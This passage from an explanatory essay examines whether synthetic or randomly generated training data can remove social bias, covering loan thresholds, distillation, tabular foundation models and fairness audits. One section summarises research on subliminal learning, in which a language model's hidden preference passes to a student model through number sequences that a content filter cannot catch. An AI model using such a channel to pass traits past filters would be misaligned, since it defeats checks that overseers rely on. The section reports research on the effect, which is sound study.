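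Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that public agencies without a predictive model usually rank people by written categories. They cite a study of housing vouchers in which these categories reflected a loose mixture of aims, with some favouring people whom officials considered deserving, some those with local ties, and others those with health needs. If an agency used such rules to label millions of random applications, every label would be correct according to the rules, and a model could learn to apply the rules without error. The preference for local ties would still disadvantage people who had recently moved to the area.

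A simulator involves similar choices, though they may be harder to see. To generate repayment outcomes, the lender's programmer might assume that people who often change jobs are more likely to default. If seasonal workers change jobs every year but repay reliably, the simulator will generate too many defaults for them. Running it a billion times would give a more precise estimate of its assumed default rate, but would not bring that rate closer to the real one.

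### Which errors cost more, and where the threshold lies

Even with a good outcome and an accurate model, somebody has to turn probabilities into decisions. Suppose the lender gains G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, lending is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold for approval. Suppose the model correctly estimates that applicants with a long credit history have a 90 percent chance of repaying and those with a short history have a 70 percent chance. If the lender gains 10 on a good loan and loses 20 on a bad one, the threshold is 67 percent and the lender approves everyone. If the lender decides to count each default as a loss of 40, the threshold rises to 80 percent and the lender refuses everyone with a short history, although seven out of ten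 of them would have repaid.

If 20 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B have short histories, approval rates fall from 100 percent in both groups to 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. Among people who would repay, the lender now approves 84 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B. The inputs, labels and model are the same as before, and only the lender's view of the cost of a default has changed.

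The calculation also leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. A reliable borrower who cannot get a loan might lose a house or a business, while the lender loses only its profit of 10. Counting the applicant's loss as well would lower the threshold.

Hospitals face a similar choice with warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of one widely used system that missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms, which staff may begin to ignore. Hospitals have to judge how many false alarms to accept to save one life, and they can't get that judgment from a dataset, whether its inputs are random or real.

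### Labels that are mathematical facts

Many labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal. For labels like these, the claim about random data holds, because the labelling rule cannot contain prejudice and a model that learns it perfectly inherits none from the labels. This covers most of the arithmetic, logic and board-game examples above, as well as the fractals of Kataoka and colleagues, whose categories are defined by a formula.

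Using a model can be unfair even when its labels are mathematical facts, because someone has to decide that those facts should determine what happens to people. For example, the length of a delivery route is a mathematical fact, but a firm that always chooses the shortest route may serve the same remote village last every day, even if it solves the problem perfectly. The firm could instead minimise the longest wait for any customer, which is just as mathematical and would produce different routes.

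Eligibility under a written rule is similar. If a benefit requires five years of residence, someone with four years does not qualify. A program can label every applicant correctly under this rule, but the labels do not show whether five years is a fair requirement.

### Labels from another model

When no formula is available and human labels are too expensive, developers often label the inputs with a trained model. Training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. If the lender labels uniform inputs with a teacher, the earlier result for covariate shift applies with the teacher in place of the true rule. The student's extra loss reaches zero only if its outputs match the teacher's on every input that the program can draw.

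Suppose the teacher learned from the lender's old records and relies partly on postcode. It gives high earners a 98 percent chance of repaying if they live in a favoured postcode and a 70 percent chance if they do not. A student that matches the teacher on uniform draws will reproduce both figures. With an approval threshold of 80 percent, the student will refuse every high earner from an unfavoured postcode, although all of them would repay. The second step of the random-data argument is true of the student's inputs, because none of them came from real applicants, but its labels contain what the teacher learned from real people.

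The student's training determines how closely it copies the teacher. Its errors can be uneven, as described in the previous section, so it could match the teacher on 99.9 percent of possible forms and differ on all the forms that seasonal workers might submit. These differences could accidentally make the student fairer or less fair than the teacher.

The cellular automata of Lee and colleagues do not have this problem, although a neural network generates them. That network has random weights and has never been trained, so it has no biases from real data to pass on. The risk depends on whether the model that supplies the labels learned from real data.

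In the loan example, anyone could find the bias in the student's training data, because the labels are lower for some postcodes. Experiments with language models suggest that a teacher can also pass on preferences that are not recognisable in the data.

### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025, and many researchers have since repeated and extended their experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

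1. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, which tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. It receives a few random three-digit numbers and has to continue the sequence.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a copy of the original model without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
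5. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", with 100 answers to each.

Here, the random numbers in the request are the inputs and the teacher's continuation is the label. Neither contains any reference to an animal. The filter can be strict. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original experiments discarded 23 to 38 percent of the number data. Yet the student often names the teacher's animal much more than it did before training. The teacher's preference slightly changes how often it chooses certain numbers, and a filter that checks each answer for forbidden content cannot detect that change.

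In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 number sequences per teacher. Before training, the model named a cat in 8 percent of its answers when asked which animal it loved. Students trained on the sequences from a cat-loving teacher did so in 42 percent.

They also tested a teacher that hates cats, which earlier studies had not done. Its students said they loved cats in 39 percent of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher. These students seem to have picked up the topic of cats more than the teacher's opinion of them. But this varied between traits. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of a teacher that hated it.

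Other studies have replicated the basic result. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it for animals and numbers in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to student models in eight new training tasks as well as in the numbers task.

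### Why a shared base model matters

The effect mostly disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models, which are the trained models that developers adapt into more specialised versions. In ordinary distillation, by contrast, a student of any design can learn to copy a teacher's loan decisions.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, and adding a fixed list to them can shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. Such a list is a steering vector. Blank and colleagues calculated one for the teacher by subtracting its average activations under a neutral instruction from those under the instruction to love cats:

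v_teacher = average activations with the cat instruction − average activations with a neutral one

They calculated the student's vector in the same way, from its activations before and after training, and it pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was generating numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's new preference.

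On this account, the vector has effects related to meaning, such as a tendency to mention cats, and the filter removes any trace of them. The vector also has meaningless side effects on the choice of numbers, which depend on the quirks of a particular model. A student with the same quirks can predict the numbers better by learning the same vector, and it acquires the preference for cats as a result. Learning that vector does not help a student with different quirks predict the numbers.

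Another experiment supports the idea that these quirks are meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as both teacher and student. If the preference had been carried by meaningful associations, such as the link between cats and the number nine through their "nine lives", the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in the Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in the Llama model. They also cite Cloud and colleagues, who showed a similar transfer in small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, again only when teacher and student started from the same weights.

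Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the mechanism. They found that students acted as if they had a steering vector only when the teacher had been given one directly, not when the teacher had a written instruction, as in the usual procedure. The two teams may disagree because they mostly studied different models and measured activations differently.

Using a different base model may not give complete protection either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a finding that ordinary text can carry a trait between models with different architectures, and that most earlier attempts may have failed because they used numbers.

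### Is the effect an artefact?

Most of these experiments train the student by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is cheaper than changing all of a model's weights. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here A and B are small matrices that training adjusts, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be.

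Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the rank r. The untrained model named a wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher biased toward wolves, the figure was 1 percent at rank 2, 21 percent at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The rank that produced the strongest effect also differed between animals.

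The system prompt mattered just as much. At rank 8, a student trained and tested with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT named a wolf in 98 percent of its answers. When it was tested without a system prompt, the figure was 13 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context, and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning, in three different models, but they interpret this result differently. They found that students could still learn the teacher's vector under full fine-tuning, though more weakly and less consistently, so they see LoRA as strengthening a general process until it affects behaviour. They also found that the effect depended on the training algorithm, and that plain gradient descent did not produce it.

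Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it may matter more than the word "artefact" suggests, because LoRA is a common way to adapt models. However, a preference that disappears when the system prompt changes is much less worrying than one that affects every answer. The experiments also tested only harmless preferences, mostly for animals and colours, and did not test whether a prejudice against a group of people would pass to a student in the same way.

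This uncertainty matters most to a developer who asks a language model for "random" data. In the number experiments, the starting numbers were random, but a model trained on human text wrote the continuations. If the lender asked a language model to invent applicants, their ages and incomes might look random, but they would be that model's outputs. An ordinary random number generator, which has learned nothing from people, can fill in the same fields.

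## Does bias return when the model is later given real data?

A network trained only on fractals or cellular automata cannot assess a loan or write an English sentence until it is given real examples. Two common ways to provide them are fine-tuning, which continues training on real data and changes the model's weights, and in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts real examples in the input next to the case that needs an answer. Both methods expose the model to real data.

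### How TabPFN reads a real table

TabPFN is the best case to study because its pre-training is entirely artificial and its use is entirely real. It works on tables like the lender's, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. Its pre-training repeats these steps millions of times:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model, which is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes plus some noise.
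2. It runs the equations many times to fill a table, and one column serves as the label.
3. It hides the labels of some rows.
4. The network predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

The network learns a general procedure for working out a rule from a table this way, but nothing about loans. The lender then supplies past applicants with their outcomes and a new applicant without one, and the network predicts the missing outcome in a single pass.

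In theory, the prediction approximates an average over all the causal models that could have produced the table:

p(y | x, D) = Σ over φ of p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | D)

Here D is the real table, φ is a possible causal model, and p(φ | D) is the probability of that model given the table. Pre-training determines only the prior probability of each model, which a few rows of the table can outweigh.

Suppose only two rules are possible, "approve high incomes" and the prejudiced manager's rule, "approve high incomes from favoured postcodes". Suppose also that 10 percent of labels depart from the true rule, and that the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the income rule. The lender is nine times as likely to refuse a high earner from another postcode under the manager's rule as under the income rule. One such refusal cuts the odds to 11 to 1, and a second cuts them to about 1.2 to 1. After the third,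 the manager's rule has a probability of 88 percent. If the manager had labelled the 200 applicants described earlier, the table would contain 40 such refusals.

TabPFN would then reproduce the manager's rule for new applicants, including its demographic parity gap of 30 points. The model would be working as intended, since its task is to continue the pattern in the table.

### A planted correlation

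Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, give three reasons why training on random causal models might still help with fairness indirectly. Training on causal structures might favour stable relationships over accidental ones. Training on many different tables might help when the people the model is used on differ from those in the examples. Averaging over explanations might prevent overfitting when a table has few rows from some group.

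The experiments used four standard datasets: Heart (303 patients), Bank (5,000 customers), Law (about 21,000 law students) and Adult (about 48,000 people from a US census). The protected attributes were age and sex for Heart, education and family for Bank, and race and sex for Law and Adult. The experiments compared TabPFN, and a version of it fine-tuned on each dataset, with three ordinary models trained from scratch: logistic regression, a random forest of 50 small decision trees, and a small neural network.

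Without any tampering, the results were mixed. On the Heart dataset, TabPFN was right 96 percent of the time and logistic regression 84 percent. For one of the two protected attributes, TabPFN had a smaller equalised odds gap than logistic regression (5 points compared with 20) but a larger demographic parity gap (30 points compared with 23).

Liu and colleagues then created a false correlation by adding a column of random numbers centred on 1 for people with a positive label and on 0 for everyone else. In the test data they moved the centre for positive cases to −1, so a model that relied on the column would get many of those cases wrong. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after this change.

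| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 87% | 70% | 56% | 51% |
| Bank | 97% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Adult | 82% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Law | 27% | 62% | 28% | 25% |

On Heart, TabPFN clearly relied less on the planted column than the other models. On Law, TabPFN kept only 27 percent of its predictions and its accuracy fell to 21 percent, while the random forest was still right 56 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme imbalances in the Law data caused this result.

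The Bank and Adult results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the reversal changed the column only for people with positive labels. After the reversal, every model's accuracy on Adult was between 74 and 77 percent. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have scored about the same, because about 76 percent of the people in Adult have a negative label. The paper's conclusion that TabPFN is robust to false correlations therefore depends mainly on results from 303 heart patients, and the Law results contradict it.

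The reversal can also make an unfair model look fair, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer has a small demographic parity gap even if that answer is often wrong. On Heart, logistic regression had a gap of 7 points after the reversal, compared with 25 for TabPFN, but it was right 49 percent of the time.

### A group with missing members

The second test is closer to how real records become biased. Liu and colleagues removed 70 percent of one subgroup, then drew tables of 500 people from the remaining data. In Adult, the subgroup was women who work long hours, chosen because they might be less willing to report their income. In Law, it was minority students with high admission test scores. For comparison, they also drew tables of 500 people at random.

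Removing records based on their outcome has been described as covariate shift, but it changes more than the mix of inputs. Suppose a lender's table records only each person's group and whether they repaid, and 50 of the 100 people in group B repaid. If 70 percent of those 50 are missing from the table, 15 of the remaining 65 people repaid, and group B's repayment rate falls from 50 to 23 percent in the table. The relationship between group and repayment then differs from the one in the population, even though every remaining record is accurate. A predictor that fits the table accurately will underestimate group B's repayment rate.

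For Adult, these are the gaps in percentage points, averaged over race and sex:

| Model | Parity gap, random table | Parity gap, after removal | Odds gap, random table | Odds gap, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 16 | 23 | 29 | 34 |
| Random forest | 12 | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Neural network | 16 | 25 | 25 | 32 |
| Logistic regression | 13 | 21 | 25 | 37 |

After the removal, TabPFN's demographic parity gap was 23 points, compared with 16 for the random forest, but part of that difference was already there. The removal widened TabPFN's gap more than the random forest's, but less than those of the neural network and logistic regression. Fine-tuning TabPFN on the table did not change any of its figures.

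Results were less consistent on the other datasets. On Heart, TabPFN had the smallest equalised odds gap of all the models, 8 points after the removal. On Law, its gap was 33 points, compared with 23 for the random forest, although the paper lists Law among its successes. Every model's equalised odds gap on Law and Bank was smaller after the removal than before, so deleting members of a disadvantaged group does not reliably widen this gap.

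A supporter of random pre-training can point to TabPFN's high accuracy on small tables and to Heart, where a shortcut that misled the other models had less effect on it. Liu and colleagues also report that TabPFN had an unusually small demographic parity gap when given data on 500 people from Adult, though in the comparison above, with tables of the same size, its gap on the random table was among the largest. A critic can point to the removal test, since a model can't learn from artificial tables who is missing from a real one.

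### Would pre-training on real tables have been worse?

Testing whether artificial pre-training data are fairer than real data requires comparing TabPFN with a similar model pre-trained on real tables. Comparisons with logistic regression and random forests cannot show this because those methods have no pre-training. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) includes one such model, TabDPT, alongside TabPFN and TabICL, which learned only from artificial tables.

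TabDPT did not consistently have the largest fairness gaps, as it should have if models took most of their bias from pre-training data. Its fairness was often similar to that of the other two models and sometimes better, and no model was the fairest across the datasets. The three models also differ in other ways, which could hide a small benefit from artificial data. But all three received the same real examples at the time of use, and those examples seem to have mattered more than pre-training.

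Kenfack and colleagues also varied the number of real examples from 100 to 5,000. Accuracy rose substantially with more examples, while unfairness rose slightly at first and levelled off after about 700.

### Repairing the examples

Since the bias is in the examples, the simplest fix is to change them. Kenfack and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with TabPFN. In one task, the model predicted whether people in Alabama earned more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute.

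| Change to the examples | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 14.2 points |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 81.0% | 14.1 points |
| Features altered to remove correlation with gender | 81.4% | 26.8 points |
| Only people whose gender is hard to infer | 80.1% | 8.9 points |

Balancing the numbers of men and women barely helped, because it changes how many women the model sees but not the relation between job, hours and income among them. In this real table too, balancing changes P(X) but not P(Y|X).

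Removing correlations with gender nearly doubled the gap. The method shifts each feature by one amount for men and another for women until its linear correlation with gender is zero. Suppose it adds 2.4 to every woman's weekly hours and subtracts 1.5 from every man's. If the original hours were whole numbers, the digit after the decimal point is now 4 for every woman and 5 for every man. TabPFN could infer gender from the original features 77 percent of the time and from the altered ones 100 percent of the time. When Kenfack and colleagues altered only the examples and not the new cases, this accuracy fell to 54 percent and the predictions became fairer than with no alteration.

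The method that worked best first uses a separate model to predict each person's gender. This model lists the genders it cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence, here 95 percent. TabPFN then receives only the people for whom both genders remain possible, so it has little opportunity to learn a link between gender and income. This makes the table smaller and slightly lowers accuracy. The method also has less effect when the gap is already small. In a task about public health insurance, the gap was 1.8 points without the method and 2.1 points with it.

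All three methods are meant to reduce gaps between groups, as measured by criteria such as demographic parity, and they require gender labels for at least some of the people. A lender that left group membership off its form to avoid discrimination could not use any of them.

### Training on simulated discrimination

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, changed the pre-training instead. They aim for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would get the same prediction if they had belonged to the other group. Changing only the entry for group isn't enough to test this, because group membership may have affected other entries. If people from group B live in less favoured postcodes because landlords elsewhere turned them away, the comparison has to change the postcode as well.

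FairPFN learns from about 1.5 million random causal models in which a binary protected attribute can influence the features and the outcome. Each model runs once as it is to produce a biased table, then again with every link out of the protected attribute cut to produce fair outcomes, the ones people would have had without the attribute's influence. The network must predict the fair outcomes from the biased table.

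FairPFN's training inputs are as random as TabPFN's, but it corrects for bias by using a different rule to label them. These labels can't be taken from real records, which contain only what happened. Artificial data have an advantage here because a simulator can calculate both what happened and what would have happened under different conditions.

On the real law school admissions and Adult datasets, changing the protected attribute and everything it affects moved the average prediction by less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. For individuals, the largest change was under 0.05 on the law school data and under 0.2 on Adult. These figures depend on causal diagrams that the researchers assumed, because nobody can observe what a person's record would have been in another group.

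FairPFN also handles only one protected attribute with two values, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences both that attribute and the outcome. In a test that broke this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex. The user therefore has to specify the right attribute, and correcting for it may increase bias related to another.

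### Group fairness in the pre-training

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built the more common group measures into pre-training. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 small artificial tables. In each table, a randomly chosen column served as the protected attribute.

The network has two outputs, which predict the label and the protected attribute. Training improves the second output's predictions but adjusts the rest of the network to make them worse, so that its internal activations contain as little information as possible that the second output can use. A number λ sets the weight of this goal relative to accuracy. When a bank later marks gender as the protected attribute, the same process should suppress gender and its proxies.

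The tests covered 120 tasks from US census surveys: five questions, three protected attributes and eight states. These are the averages, with gaps in points:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, version 2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| XGBoost, no pre-training | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Logistic regression, no pre-training | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 |
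| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 7.8 |

Over 120 tasks, ordinary TabPFN was more accurate than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and had almost exactly the same gaps. This is evidence that random pre-training alone does not make predictions about people fairer, and it is stronger than the evidence from Liu and colleagues' four datasets.

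FairTFM with the lower λ matched the accuracy of logistic regression and had clearly smaller gaps. To check that the fairness training was responsible, Kenfack and colleagues trained an otherwise identical network without it on the same kind of artificial tables. That network had about the same accuracy but larger gaps. A classifier could also predict the protected attribute from that network's activations almost as well as from the raw features. With activations from FairTFM at the higher λ, the classifier did little better than chance.

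FairPFN had the smallest demographic parity gap, although it was designed for a different goal. Its accuracy was low, but accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes, and FairPFN is meant to depart from outcomes attributed to discrimination. The same caution applies to FairTFM. The table doesn't show whether reducing the gap brought predictions closer to the truth. It may have done so if the records are distorted. But if two groups differ in how many people would really repay, closing the gap means refusing some people who would repay or approving some who would not.

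### Random pre-training followed by real text and images

Real data can also change the model's weights through fine-tuning or further training. Kataoka and colleagues fine-tuned their fractal-trained networks on ordinary labelled photographs, but they measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how the photographs affected social bias.

Language models are trained on far more real data than that. Lee and colleagues first trained their models on 164 million tokens (the short units a program divides its data into) of cellular automata. They then trained their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, so the automata made up less than 0.2 percent of its training data.

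That small share lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 6 percent, and the model needed far less text to match one trained on web pages alone. It also slightly raised the proportion of school mathematics problems that a smaller model solved within 32 attempts, from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

Lee and colleagues began with a complaint about human biases, but these results do not bear on it. One of their tests, a set of questions about social stereotypes called BBQ-Lite, could have, but they report only average scores for the 11-task benchmark that includes it. Those averages could improve even if the number of stereotyped answers rose or stayed the same.

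*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar head start from even simpler material: sequences from short algorithms that sort numbers, delete duplicates or merge two lists. Models that began with these sequences, as 0.1 to 0.3 percent of their training data, did better on web text, computer code and mathematics. They could also reach the usual loss with 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics. The evaluations covered language, programming and common sense, and the main results contain no measure of social bias.

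The model reaches the same loss with 55 percent as much web text, which means that it predicts web text equally well. Some of what makes web text predictable is stereotype, so needing 55 percent as much text does not imply taking in 55 percent as much bias. If the word "nurse" usually precedes "she", a model that learns faster will learn that association faster too. Needing less text would help with bias only if developers used the opportunity to be more selective about the text, which Lee and colleagues hope to do eventually.

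Larger experiments make that hope look harder to fulfil. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Starting with artificial sequences, mainly interleaved brackets, still helped at these sizes and saved at least 21 billion tokens of text for a 3-billion-parameter model. Starting with the same number of steps on ordinary text barely helped, so the benefit came from the artificial sequences themselves.

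The benefit depended on the later training data, however. It survived a thirteenfold increase in the share of mathematics but collapsed when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the web text. So far, artificial sequences have been useful mainly as preparation for training on the kind of data they were meant to replace. A small, carefully chosen body of text might work as well as the open web, but these experiments do not show that it would. Their ten general benchmarks and tests of grammar and memory also do not measure social bias.

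### What survives fine-tuning

Two older studies of image models suggest what such a test might find. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that biases from pre-training can persist after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data have been corrected to remove them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with little loss of performance.

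The first result gives a random starting point an advantage, because a network never trained on photographs of people has no stereotypes about them that could outlast careful fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tuned such a network on a well-made dataset would have one less source of bias to worry about.

The second result makes the advantage smaller and shows that it could easily disappear. If modest changes to the fine-tuning data can remove a bias already in the weights, a network pre-trained on photographs may end up just as fair with equally careful fine-tuning. If the later data have that much influence, careless fine-tuning can presumably also add a bias to a network that started without one. That last claim is an inference, because neither study tested random starting points, though the results for TabPFN suggest the same.

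Patterns that a model learns from synthetic data can also last through later training on real data, whether they help or hurt. After training on text, the models of Lee and colleagues still attended to nearby words in the early layers and distant words in the later layers, while ordinary models did the reverse. Baradad and colleagues found a preference for horizontal and vertical structure. Nobody has checked whether a preference like this would make a model less accurate for some groups of people if it lasted through fine-tuning.

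Researchers could settle much of this question by pre-training two networks of the same design, one on fractals and the other on photographs, fine-tuning both on the same records about people, and comparing the gaps between groups. They would then repeat the fine-tuning with balanced records and with distorted ones. None of the fractal, automaton or procedural studies described here ran this experiment.

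## What can a fairness audit on generated inputs measure?

Suppose a regulator wants to check the model that learned the manager's rule, which approves only applicants with a high income and a favoured postcode. The lender won't share its records, so the regulator writes a program that makes up applicants, sends them to the model and compares its decisions. The audit distribution is the distribution the program draws these applicants from. The target population is the people the lender will use the model on.

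A flip test changes only the entry for group and checks whether the model's decision changes. The result is a fact about the model, and anyone who can run the model can find it. The gap between the shares of group A and group B that the lender approves depends on both the model and the incomes and postcodes of the people in each group, so the same model can have no gap in one town and a large gap in the next.

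### Why the audit finds no gap

Suppose 60 percent of group A in the lender's town have a high income and 80 percent live in a favoured postcode. In group B, both figures are 30 percent. If income and postcode are independent within each group, the rule approves 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of group A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of group B.

The regulator's program draws income, postcode and group uniformly and independently, so a quarter of the artificial applicants in each group have both a high income and a favoured postcode. If everyone with a high income would repay, the results are:

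| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, real applicants | 48% | 9% | 39 points |
| Approved, uniform audit | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Good payers approved, real applicants | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Good payers approved, uniform audit | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The same thing happens with any model that ignores group. Let x stand for all of an applicant's features except group, and let f(x) be 1 if the model approves x and 0 if it does not. If Q is the audit distribution, the approval rate for group g is

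Q(Ŷ=1 | g) = Σₓ f(x) × Q(x | g)

When the program draws group independently of everything else, Q(x | g) equals Q(x), and the rate becomes

Σₓ f(x) × Q(x)

Group no longer appears in the formula, so both groups have the same approval rate and the demographic parity gap is zero, whatever the model does with the other features. If the correct answers also depend only on x, the equalised odds gap is zero for the same reason.

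The proof needs independence but not uniformity. If the two groups are equally large, 45 percent of the town has a high income and 55 percent lives in a favoured postcode. A regulator that matched those overall rates but still drew each feature separately would find that about 25 percent of both groups were approved, with no gap between them. Drawing more applicants doesn't help either. With 1,000 from each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2 points, and a larger sample brings the result closer to zero, further from the real gap of 39 points.

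The flip test also finds nothing, because the model does not use the entry for group. The regulator now has two clean results for a lender that approves members of group A more than five times as often as members of group B. Both results are correct, since the model would approve both groups equally often in a population where group was unrelated to income and postcode. It would be a mistake to conclude that it approves them equally often in the town.

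*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a similar case. Loan software that looks only at income and savings, not age, will still approve older people more often if they are richer. The paper uses the term "apparent discrimination" for a score measured on a restricted set of inputs, such as a bank's own customers.

They also proved that, over the full input space, the gap between groups can never exceed the share of inputs that fail the flip test. With two groups, every possible applicant from group A has a twin in group B who differs only in group. Suppose that in 8 of every 100 such pairs the model approves only the twin from group A, and in 5 pairs only the twin from group B. The flip test finds a change in 13 percent of pairs, while the approval rates differ by 8 − 5 = 3 points. If no pair differs, the rates must be equal. So, over the full input space, an exhaustive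 flip test would catch any discrimination that a gap measured on uniform inputs can reveal.

### Counting flips by random sampling

Trying every possible input is rarely practical, so Galhotra and colleagues built a tool called Themis that estimates the share of discriminatory inputs, those whose decision changes in a flip test. It works as follows:

1. The user lists the possible values of every feature and names the protected attribute.
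2. Themis draws an input uniformly at random and runs the model on it.
3. It runs the model again on every version of that input that differs only in the protected attribute.
4. If any of the answers differ, it counts the input as discriminatory.
5. It repeats this until the margin of error is small enough.

If a share p of the r inputs so far were discriminatory, the margin of error is

z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

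where z depends on the level of confidence and is about 2.58 for 99 percent. A margin of 5 percentage points never takes more than about 664 inputs, however long the form is.

This stopping rule can end the audit too early when discriminatory inputs are rare. If the first batch contains none, p is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, and Themis stops. A model that discriminates on 3 percent of inputs would pass a batch of 100 about one time in 20. If the lender's model used group only for seasonal workers, who account for 1/1024 of the possible forms, it would pass about 91 percent of the time.

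Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight programs, trained on census and credit data. Twelve of the versions used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender, changed its answer for 11.3 percent of inputs when gender changed. Its rates of favourable answers for men and women differed by only 0.5 percentage points, because it favoured men on some inputs and women on others. Comparing the two rates would therefore have missed nearly all of the discrimination. The same tree changed its answer for 38.4 percent of inputs when race changed.

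These figures have some sampling error. Another version had a gap of 8.9 points between men and women but a flip rate of 7.2 percent, which the theorem rules out for exact values. The paper also describes the 11 percent as a share of "individuals", which could mislead readers because those individuals were randomly generated.

Random draws are an inefficient way to find rare cases. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool that searches for discriminatory inputs in two phases. The first draws inputs at random across the whole space and applies the flip test, as Themis does. The second makes small changes to the unprotected features of the discriminatory inputs already found, on the assumption that more lie nearby. In the paper's tests, up to 70 percent of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, and retraining models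 on those inputs improved fairness by up to 94 percent.

The 70 percent measures how well the search works. It could be far higher than the share of discriminatory inputs in the whole space, because the second phase searches near the discriminatory inputs the first phase found. Estimating that share requires purely random draws, so the estimate means the same thing as a Themis score.

According to a later survey, also called *Fairness Testing* (2022), the low success rate of random generation led researchers to use search. Even so, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) says that both Themis and Aequitas can miss many combinations of features for which a model discriminates.

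### Certifying a share of the input space

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including those that sampling would miss. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that divides the input space into regions and works out which answers a network can give in each. A region is fair if changing the protected attribute never changes the answer there. Libra then adds up the sizes of the parts where changing the attribute does change the answer.

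Their worked example is a small network that decides on credit from two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. Libra showed that for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, people who asked for the same amount could get different answers because of their age. That range is 21 percent of the input space (0.75 − 0.54 = 0.21). Libra left out amounts above 0.75 to save time, so the example doesn't show whether age affects decisions there.

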